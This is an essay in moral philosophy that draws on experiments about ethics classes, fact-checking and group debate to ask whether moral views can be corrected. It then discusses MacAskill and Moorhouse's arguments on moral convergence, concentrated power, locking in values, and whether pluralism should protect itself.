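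In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels against eating meat, and the rest read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group then discussed its article for fifty minutes, and students could also watch a related video. About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

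The philosophers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, a cutoff meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Many students seem to have eaten slightly less meat, and only one seems to have become a vegetarian. The effect probably lasted at least several weeks.

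Other results were less encouraging. Students' opinions about meat correlated only weakly with what they bought (r = −0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. The students also received vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only about 10% of those who used one chose a meal without meat. But only a third used their vouchers, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The charity article may even have backfired, since students who had read it had weaker intentions than the others to avoid expensive luxuries.

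Repeating the experiment has strengthened the main result. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer report the same result among 730 students on three other large courses, and note that Jalil and colleagues found a similar decline in 2020.

It is harder to tell what persuaded the students. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, although they had all read the same article. A student may have changed her mind because Rachels's article convinced her, because the video upset her or because she admired her teacher. Or she may have always thought it wrong to make animals suffer without a good reason, and only then learned how farm animals live. In that case she corrected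 a factual belief and applied a value she already held.

### When only the facts change

Correcting a person's factual belief often doesn't change their evaluation. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments run during the 2016 American presidential election. In one, 1,203 people from a polling company's panel and 2,983 online workers read either an unrelated article or a report of Donald Trump's convention speech, which suggested that crime was rising. Some versions of the report added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen a great deal since the early 1990s.

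The participants then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a greater increase. In the polling panel, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the FBI figures and 3.31 with them. Those who also read a statement by Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures averaged 3.62, still lower than without the figures. Trump's supporters thought the article with the fact-check was less accurate and less fair than the one without it, but it still made their ratings of crime more accurate. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

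For the other experiment, Nyhan and his colleagues asked 1,546 people to watch the first presidential debate and, as soon as it ended, questioned those who came back. Trump had claimed that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of the participants read a correction explaining that unemployment in both states had fallen. It made both Trump's supporters and his opponents more accurate. Five days later, the correction had made no difference to how they planned to vote.

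Correcting people's factual beliefs often has little effect on their attitudes. Coppock and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier research as showing that fact-checks reliably make beliefs more accurate, that this effect fades but remains detectable, and that the effect on attitudes towards the politician being fact-checked is "minuscule at best". Carey and colleagues (2024) note that few researchers have asked whether correcting a specific claim also changes people's more general beliefs and attitudes.

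These results show that a person can fully accept a correction without changing the evaluation that seemed to go with it, as the official could accept the examination marks and still believe in rank. They don't show that people ignore facts when they judge right and wrong, because an opinion of a candidate isn't quite a moral view, and supporters may reasonably think that one false claim about crime matters little compared with everything else they like about him.

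### Reasons against a decision already made

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. Most kept to their first decision whatever they read, though those who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than those who saw only supporting ones. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side as better.

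Some of this is probably stubbornness, but someone who has just chosen between two options may already have thought of the main reasons on each side, so she learns nothing new by reading them again. A physicist who keeps her theory after hearing objections she has already considered isn't being irrational. Rachels's article may have had more effect because its details about farming were new to many students. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues also chose the topic partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unsettled.

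People resist changing their views more when they see an issue as a moral one. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review experiments in which people who saw a moral basis for their attitude were less likely to give in to a group that disagreed with them and less likely to change their attitude after reading persuasive arguments. This resistance is useful when a crowd is wrong, and it helps to explain how a few people could oppose slavery when nearly everyone around them accepted it. But it also makes moral mistakes harder to correct, and it weakens the comparison with factual correction, because people seldom feel that changing their minds about a factual question, such as whether unemployment has risen, is a betrayal.

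Moral judgements change, but the changes don't always have much to do with reasons. Rehren (2020) compared people's judgements about dilemmas and their answers to two moral questionnaires over time, and found that reconsidering the reasons could not easily explain their changes of mind. Yet people seem to think that moral views should change only for a reason. As *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* points out, nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday will probably have to explain herself. Her explanation may well have nothing to do with why she changed her mind.

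Longer teaching seems to change moral views more than a list of reasons does. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, attribute students' changes of view to less reliance on their first reactions. That makes the changes sound like improvements, but first reactions can be sound. Huck Finn, for example, did better by following his than by following the principles he had learned.

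### Three strangers and two minutes

Defenders of pluralism care most about what happens when people who disagree talk to each other. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) studied this with two live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people. Each person rated, from 0 to 10, how acceptable controversial actions were in four scenarios, such as an abortion after twenty weeks of pregnancy. Then they formed groups of three, discussed each scenario for up to two minutes and tried to agree on a rating. Afterwards they rated the actions again in private.

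Groups whose members started further apart were less likely to agree. Groups were more likely to agree if the people at the extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and his colleagues call such middle people "confident grays". The middle person had the most influence on the group's number, and neither a simple average nor one weighted by confidence could account for how much. The people at the extremes moved towards each other in their private ratings only when their group agreed.

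Talking about moral questions doesn't always drive people apart. Discussion made the group's average opinion more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%, and the shifts towards the middle were larger. These conversations may also be easier than people think. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that pairs who discussed a moral issue face to face agreed more often than was expected by people who only imagined such a conversation.

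The groups' behaviour fits negotiation better than discovery. Suppose three people rate an action 0, 9 and 10. Their average is about 6.3, but the middle rating is 9, so if the group follows the middle person, it will end up more extreme than it began. If the third person had rated the action 1 instead of 10, the middle rating would have been 1, and the group would probably have moved the other way. In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Marcus Arvan argues that people become more polarised partly because they think they can discover moral truths, and that they would be more willing to compromise if they thought they created moral truths by negotiating. Perhaps they would, but if moral truths were made that way, nobody could say that a fair compromise had missed the truth, and correcting a mistake in it would mean negotiating again.

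### Different answers and better answers

Before their moral debates, Navajas and his colleagues used almost the same procedure to ask another crowd factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Averaging the answers that small groups agreed on gave a much more accurate estimate than averaging everyone's answers from before the discussion. The researchers could judge accuracy because they knew the correct answers. In the moral debates, they could measure how often groups agreed and how far people's views moved, but not whether they had moved in the right direction.

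The fact-checking experiments had the same advantage, because Nyhan and his colleagues could use the FBI's figures to call the change from 4.17 to 3.31 among Trump's supporters a correction. When 43% of students in one group and 29% in another think factory-farmed meat is unethical, we can call the difference a correction only if we already think that eating such meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues chose the subject partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good reasoning should move students in one direction if it moves them at all. That is a sensible way to choose a subject, but it makes the philosophers' agreement the standard for what counts as a correction.

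Suppose teaching assistants at a university in the official's province believe in hereditary rank. They give students a well-written article on the duty to honour one's ancestors, and after a fifty-minute discussion, more students agree with the article and fewer low-born students apply for public posts. This experiment would show as much responsiveness as the one in Riverside.

Psychologists sometimes find that reflection and group discussion push people's moral judgements in opposite directions. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that people who thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas became more sensitive to moral norms. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the psychologists did not control which reasons people thought about. Keshmirian (2022) found that people were more willing to break a moral rule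 to benefit the greatest number when they talked face to face in groups of four or five than when they judged alone. The effect disappeared when they judged alone again, perhaps because the group had briefly made it less distressing to break the rule. If reflection and discussion lead to different judgements, we need some other way to tell which one improves people's judgement.

Better experiments could answer part of the question. Researchers could give some people a sound argument and others an argument with a hidden contradiction or a false factual claim, and see whether only the sound one persuades people. If so, we would know that people respond to the quality of an argument and not merely to eloquence or a likeable teacher. That would also be evidence against Hassan's suggestion that moral agreement comes from pressure and conformity. But an argument against factory farming and an argument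 for honouring one's ancestors can both be consistent and free of factual mistakes, and psychologists can't test which of them starts from the right values.

Which answers count as better also depends on what morality is. According to idealised subjectivism, a student has corrected a mistake if she would keep her new view after learning more and reflecting longer. Researchers could gather evidence of this by asking her again a year later, after she has heard several more arguments. According to realism, whether she has corrected a mistake depends on whether her new view is true, and her keeping it for a year wouldn't settle that.

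### Whether people control their moral judgement

In 2021 the philosophers Michael Klenk and Hanno Sauer raised a more basic doubt. People usually assume that a society makes moral progress because its members come to judge moral questions more accurately. As *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* explains, Klenk and Sauer think we lack the control over our own minds that this would take. The argument runs:

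1. Moral progress requires people to form more accurate moral judgements.
2. To do this, people must be able to control how they form them.
3. People have too little of this control.
4. So moral progress of this kind is out of reach.

The experiments give step 3 some support. The people in Stanley's study did not decide to prefer the reasons on their own side, and students who came to disapprove of factory farming often went on buying meat. But step 3 can't be the full explanation, because people are also bad at controlling their factual judgements. Millikan's successors were biased towards his figure for the electron's charge, but their experiments still corrected them. Lack of control does more harm in ethics because there is less outside the mind to correct the errors it causes.

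One reply, which *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* takes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, is that people make moral progress by coming to see others more accurately, with less attention to themselves. Murdoch described a woman who thinks her son has married a common, noisy girl. The woman suspects that she may be snobbish and jealous, so she looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. She couldn't have changed her opinion at will, but she could choose to keep looking. This is a believable account of how people improve. Still, Murdoch knew that the woman might have been deceiving herself, and someone could come to think better of a charming fraudster in the same way.

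A pluralist can reply that people don't have to control their own judgement if others are free to criticise it. Stanley's participants considered a list of reasons by themselves, but in ordinary life a friend can notice that someone has dodged an argument and raise it again later. This may be the best answer to Klenk and Sauer, but it depends on the friend having a different bias and on the person caring what the friend thinks.

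Moral progress may also require less of people than Klenk and Sauer suppose. In *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, Bodlović and Kudlek (2025) argue that any theory of moral progress must make it achievable for ordinary people, whose reasoning is limited. They compare theories that explain progress as gaining moral knowledge with those that explain it as gaining moral understanding, and slightly prefer the first because they are less demanding. A child may know that slavery is wrong because everyone she trusts has told her so, long before she could explain why. Most people also know that the Earth goes round the Sun because others have told them. But a child in Fitzhugh's Virginia would have been told by people she trusted that slavery was right, and would have felt just as sure of it.

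This is also a reason to doubt that schools reliably improve people's values. Rehren and Sauer (2024) argue in *Another Brick in the Wall?* that moral education often mainly preserves a society's values, and that when it does change them, it is far from clear that the change will usually be for the better. Most teachers grew up in the same society as their pupils' parents, and they tend to pass on the beliefs they share with those parents. The students in Riverside had teachers whose view of meat most Americans did not share, which may be why a single class could change so many opinions. A society where people with unusual values are free to teach will probably change its mind more often than one where they aren't, but some of those teachers will spread mistaken views that the society then adopts.

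## What each view implies for pluralism and irreversible control

A single ruler who kept teachers with mistaken values out of the schools would also keep out anyone who might correct him, though perhaps he could correct himself if he thought about morality for long enough. In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future. In a Forethought summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that he has heard this even from people with quite anti-realist views. If these people are right, concentrating power would not end moral correction, so step 3 of the error-correction argument is false.

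### Whether a dictator would find the good

These readers expect what MacAskill and Moorhouse call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Under good conditions, most people with power would arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. It would then matter little who held power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of convergence is unlikely. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island, where nobody is likely to arrive by accident. Some people therefore have to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks nothing is better. If she would continue even after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but not, in this sense, about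 the good. Most people seem to be more like Alice than like seekers of moral truth. Politicians, for instance, choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong.

Their main argument is that we shouldn't expect convergence whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. Some philosophers think moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. If they are right, people who suspect the truth would require large sacrifices may avoid learning it, as some avoid a lecture on how much they ought to give to charity. Other philosophers think someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being any less inclined to do it. If they are right, everyone might learn the truth without acting on it.

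The argument is weaker against Railton, because facts about people's interests need not be strange, and people often care about each other's interests already. But his view gives a different reason to doubt the dictator, who could reflect for a thousand years without hearing from subjects who are afraid to complain.

If realism is false, there is no independent moral truth to draw people's views together. On the simplest subjectivism, accurate convergence would mean that everyone came to share your present preferences, which won't happen. Idealised subjectivists could hope that everyone's values would converge after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would require everyone to reflect in the same way, and a subjectivist who says that one way is objectively right has brought back the kind of standard subjectivism was meant to avoid. If people choose their own ways of reflecting,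 they are unlikely to converge, because each must decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory and how far to depart from their present views. Even two utilitarians who valued only pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant. Derek Parfit noticed that satisfying a great thirst, solving an intellectual problem and reading a tragedy have no obvious quality in common.

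People now agree about a good deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of this agreement is about things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of these as they want, they may disagree about what to use them for. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, while the US federal government was trying to stamp out polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

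### Reflection as a random walk

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people's moral views may be fairly similar now only because nobody has reflected for very long. They picture reflection as a walk through the space of possible views that is at least partly random. Two people who set off from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but a slight difference in direction will take them far apart over a hundred miles.

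In the mathematical version, everyone starts at the same point and takes independent random steps. A person's typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, and the typical distance between two people is √2 times as great. If each step is one unit long, a person is typically about 10 units from the start and 14 from anyone else after 100 steps, and about 100 and 141 units after 10,000 steps.

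The result is very different if something guides the walkers. Suppose that before each random step, everyone also moves a tenth of the way towards one particular view, as the councillors did when they responded to the right answer. However long they walk, they will typically be only about 2 units from that view and 3 from each other. So the random walk shows what to expect if nothing guides reflection, but it isn't evidence that nothing does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that widespread convergence would require something about the world to draw people to the same views, such as much stronger arguments for the correct one. Even then, an inherited bias could draw everyone to the wrong view.

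Some commenters objected that after reflection they would still want others, especially people like themselves, to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that reflection might change everyone enormously, and that expecting your values to stay close to other people's is like a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good answer to someone who relies on present similarities, but a weaker one to someone who simply wants others to live as they choose, since that wish doesn't depend on similarity.

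Another objection, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, is that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume without argument that if there are moral truths and people can find them, they will do so by reflection. Anyone who thinks people learn moral truths in another way should promote that way instead. For Railton, this would mean protecting protest, which is much harder to combine with a dictatorship than private reflection.

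Someone could also defend the dictator without being a moral realist. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes such a defense using "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what a person would want if he knew more and had thought for much longer. It grants that powerful people are more likely than others to have some bad traits, but denies that this is much evidence of how they would behave after an enormous amount of reflection. It also grants that most animals and AI systems would end up with quite different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible that humans would converge with each other but not with other minds, because what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one narrow target. Someone who would be satisfied with a future free of hunger, slavery and torture may not need so much agreement. But the dictator would still have to reflect and then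 act on his conclusions, and reflection made the official's colleague stricter.

### What diversity adds if there is a moral truth

A realist can still defend pluralism as a way of finding errors, provided that something in a divided society responds to the moral facts. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how this might work if advanced AI allowed a few people to take control of the future. A lone dictator might be surrounded by people who depend on him and won't argue. If ten or a hundred powerful people disagreed, each would have to answer the others as equals. Someone with rare values could also develop the best case for them and might persuade the others.

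Even if nobody persuaded anyone else, it could help to have a few powerful people with the right values. The essay gives a simple model of this, in which people bid for resources in space. Most of them are easily satisfied and don't much care what happens in distant galaxies. A few, whom we can call saints, want to use those galaxies in the best possible way, while a few rivals want them for something incompatible. The saints and rivals divide the distant galaxies, so the share of possible value that the future achieves is the number of saints divided by the number of saints and rivals together. If one person in 10,000 is a saint and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected share depends on how many people hold power:

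| People with power | Expected share of possible value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

The gains level off because adding people eventually brings in rivals as often as saints. If a single person could destroy everything, each extra person would also add to that danger. Using rough guesses about how common such people are, the essay estimates that the best number is about 10,000 in that case, and up to a million if the danger is small. Its author thinks the true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it.

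The model is a good argument against a dictator or a small junta, but a weak one for democracy, because a million people sharing power do as well in it as eight billion. It also doesn't model correction, since nobody in it learns anything and the "correct" values are the ones its author would endorse after reflection. A realist who thinks hereditary rank is unjust might not be satisfied with this arrangement, because even if the reformers bought a distant province and ran it well, the low-born in the colleague's district would still be shut out of the posts.

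### Improving by one's own standards and solving problems

Subjectivists and expressivists can value critics because critics help people improve by their own standards, as the petition helped both officials. But this is a better argument for free criticism than for divided power. A dictator who wanted to improve by his own standards could pay people to disagree with him, and he might learn a good deal if he punished none of them. The low-born would still have reason to object, because even his improved standards might give their interests no weight.

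Expressivists can also ask whether they like the direction in which open debate moves people. If Strimling is right that open debate favours arguments from harm and fairness, expressivists who care most about these can call the changes improvements and welcome debate for that reason, while those who care most about authority and loyalty have reason to restrict it. Similarly, relativists can recommend pluralism only to societies whose codes support it or whose members are breaking their own codes without noticing.

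For a pragmatist, people with different values are useful because they notice different problems. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a public exchange with Moorhouse, a reader suggested thinking of society more as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea than as one sailing to an island. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse think we will probably miss the island, the reader asked why we shouldn't concentrate on improving the ship so that it reliably moves to better regions. This is close to Kitcher's idea of progress from present problems. It is sensible advice where people agree which regions are better, but the official and his colleague would disagree about that as much as about the island.

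*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that a combination of markets and democracy would be the best system even for a far future in which people have settled other planets. It notes that Marx predicted a crisis of capitalism that did not come, partly because democratic governments built welfare states that nobody could have designed in advance. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, and Goldstein and Salib judge that inequality is lower. This is some evidence that liberal societies can solve problems without knowing the final answer. But nearly everyone, including Marx, thought it was bad for workers to starve, so the case is weak evidence of how liberal societies handle disputes over whether something is a problem at all.

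A society's reasons for sharing power also affect how it should make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish procedures that try to give everyone what they want from those that try to combine everyone's best guesses about what is right. Suppose that sixty villagers mildly want to turn an old graveyard into a market, and forty desperately want to leave it alone. If there is a moral truth about this and the vote is meant to find it, the forty are not more likely to be right just because they care more. But if the villagers are looking for a compromise, how strongly each side feels does matter, and the sixty should probably accept another site.

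### Pluralism as a compromise

Error theorists can't defend pluralism as a way of correcting values, but they can still prefer it to living under someone else's values. They may also want to bargain with people who disagree with them. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better for it, but neither has changed the other's mind. On a much larger scale, people who want a comfortable human future could have the Milky Way, and utilitarians could fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible.

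Groups can also pay together for things that none of their members would pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 200 people each have a pound, and each values a pound spent on such a good at one hundredth of a pound spent on himself. Nobody will pay for it alone, but if all 200 pay, each gives up one pound and gets something worth two pounds to him (200 × 0.01). In this example, the deal is worthwhile whenever more than a hundred people join. Since each person would do even better by letting the others pay, the essay argues that moral public goods are most likely to be funded when power is widely shared but a government can tax people for the goods they vote for. This supports spreading power,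 but not letting everyone opt out of paying.

Compromise has limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups that both care most about worship but worship different gods. Because each wants to use the same resources in its own way, they have less to gain from trading with each other than either has from trading with an environmentalist. A majority may also ban something that matters greatly to a minority. People may make threats too. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, the world loses at most about 2% of its possible value when bad things matter no more than good ones, but the future could be worse than nothing when bad things matter a hundred times as much. A world with many independent powers offers more chances for trade, but probably also more chances for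 threats.

### The case for stopping change

So far, the defender of pluralism has mostly assumed that it is good for values to remain open to change. But if values only drift at random, the changes don't correct mistakes. A woman who is glad that her country gave up slavery and gave women the vote then has no reason to expect her distant descendants to agree with her. The longer they reflect, the further their values are likely to be from hers. If she could make her country's current values permanent, she would seem to have good reason to do it.

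*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* concludes that if you are almost certain that future people won't converge on the correct moral views, you should try to make your own views decide the future. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes people who think that a great future must carry on recognisably human values, and that a future controlled by AI successors could contain nothing we care about, even if those successors had reflected carefully. Holding this view doesn't make someone a tyrant, and many parents would feel the same about their grandchildren.

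MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to a version of the argument in which you seek as much power as possible because nobody else would converge on your values. They ask you to compare what you could achieve in two cases:

- If nobody's values converge and you hold a billionth of the world's power, trade might bring the future to a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to you if you held all the power. If you spent your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you might raise this to a millionth.
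- If people would converge widely, the future could be worth much more. Suppose that humanity would achieve 10% of the possible value if it survived. Then raising its chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would also add a millionth of the possible value (0.1 × 0.00001), and they think a person could do better than that.

If you don't know whether people's moral views would converge, you should mostly act as if they would. This argument may persuade an ordinary person, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. It is therefore least useful against the people who could permanently determine the future.

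A better reply is that the woman can't be sure whose values would win. Suppose that ten equally strong groups are competing to fix the future. Each values a future under its own control at 100 and a future under any other group's control at 0. If they share power, each expects a future worth 30 by its present standards, even allowing for drift. Competing gives each group a one-in-ten chance of control, which is worth 10, so all of them should prefer to share. This reply doesn't require moral truth, but it does require the groups to be fairly equal. A group with more than a 30% chance of winning would do better to compete.

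She might also be mistaken about what she values. An idealised subjectivist would tell her that her considered values have authority over her present ones, and that making the present ones permanent would also make permanent every mistake she would have corrected after learning more. If she made only her values permanent, allowing debate about facts but banning complaints that something is wrong, she would probably still lose some of the facts. People often bring up a new fact by making such a complaint, as the low-born candidates did when they told the official about their examination results.

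Finally, she may not need to control everyone's future to be content with it. Moorhouse thinks you can coherently want your own part of the world to be as you like it and the rest to be free of atrocities, and expect to secure this by trade. For someone like that, drift elsewhere matters little. But if she thinks slavery would be just as terrible in a distant country a thousand years from now, she can't be indifferent to it.

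### When it pays to stay open

Most people aren't certain either that change corrects mistakes or that it is only drift. Suppose that, compared with fixing present values now, staying open gains 40 if change corrects mistakes and loses 10 if values only drift. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the probability that change corrects mistakes, the expected gain from openness is:

40p − 10(1 − p) = 50p − 10

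The expected value of staying open is positive when p, the chance of correction, is greater than 0.2. Someone who puts that chance at 30% should therefore stay open, with an expected gain of 5, even though she thinks drift is more than twice as likely. If she puts it at 10%, staying open has an expected loss of 5.

The threshold depends on how large the loss is compared with the gain. If the loss from drift were 40 instead of 10, p would have to be more than 0.5. Losses from drift may also grow with time. If they grow in proportion to the distance covered in a random walk, a loss of 10 after one century becomes a loss of 100 after a hundred centuries. If the gain from correction stayed at 40, openness would have the higher expected value only if p were greater than about 0.71. The gain might grow too, but that is a further assumption.

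She could also delay the decision. Suppose that staying open for one more generation would reveal whether change corrects mistakes, with a loss of only 2 if the change turned out to be drift. She could then stay open for good or fix her values, depending on the result. Waiting would have a positive expected gain whenever p was greater than about 0.05. But the next generation would have to interpret the result, and if its values had drifted, it would probably think they had improved.

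Whether the 40 is a gain also depends on the standard used. If the official is wrong about rank, losing his belief in it is a gain by the moral truth, if there is one, and perhaps by the values he would hold if he knew more. But it is a loss by the values he holds now, so he would expect to lose whether the change was correction or drift. The calculation can persuade him only if he wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, or at least wants to live by his considered values. If, like Alice, he cares only about the things he already cares about, he has no reason to include the 40.

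A subjectivist, who thinks that values depend on the people who hold them, faces a further problem. Later generations may be likely to correct their values by their own standards but unlikely to move closer to his considered values. If he cares about the second outcome, he has to rely on the lower probability. He therefore has little reason to leave the future open to other people unless he expects their considered values to resemble his, cares about what they would value after reflection, or lacks the power to control the future himself.

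### Whether pluralism may protect itself

If we probably hold some seriously mistaken values, our belief in pluralism might be one of them. A pluralist who makes pluralism impossible to abandon seems to be permanently imposing a value that may be mistaken, as he accuses others of doing. But if he lets people abandon it for good, one generation could prevent all later ones from correcting moral mistakes.

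Germany's constitution of 1949 takes the first course. After the Nazis had used legal powers to destroy a democracy, its drafters put human dignity and the basic principles of democratic government beyond the reach of any amendment. The Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery in a similar way. A pluralist can say the two differ because the German clause protects people's ability to object and to change their government, whereas the American one would have prevented a change that the people it harmed most were demanding. This is a real difference, and it doesn't depend on deciding who was right about slavery. But the German clause still fixes a value. Even if the official's colleague persuaded nearly everyone that only the well-born should vote, the constitution would forbid them to act on it.

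Goldstein and Salib leave much more open to change. They think liberal institutions will have to change, "perhaps radically", to govern the far future. For example, if AI systems can vote and easily copy themselves, present election rules could break down. They leave open which values should prevail and defend only the institutions, which they expect to be good at correcting errors. But the choice of institutions is also partly a question of value, and they don't propose a way to find out whether liberalism itself is a mistake. They would probably say that a liberal society could find this out by debating it and trying alternatives, as it does with other policies.

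That suggests a middle course, like the trial that Kitcher's method allows. For example, a province could let a council of the well-born govern for ten years and then have everyone vote on whether to keep it. If pluralism is a mistake, people could discover this gradually. The only rule they couldn't suspend would be the one that lets everyone reconsider. That rule would be hard to enforce, because after ten years the council might control the soldiers who were supposed to make it hold the vote.

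The argument for protecting this one rule is that a society that drops it by mistake may be unable to bring it back, whereas later generations can still drop it if keeping it was the mistake. But openness can also have irreversible results. Powerful groups that nobody controls might fight a war that ends civilisation or race to claim most of the resources in space, and then there might be nothing left to reconsider. Someone who thought this likely could reasonably want a central authority to prevent it, but would then need a way to remove that authority if it turned out to be mistaken about something else.

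The colleague might accept the rule for a different reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people don't yet know what they will value after long reflection, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure now than later. The colleague can't be sure that his descendants will be well-born, or that they will still believe in rank. If he expects the low-born to take power, he also has reason to want a rule that would let his family object. But if he is confident that the well-born will keep both their power and their beliefs, this argument gives him no reason to share either the posts or the vote.
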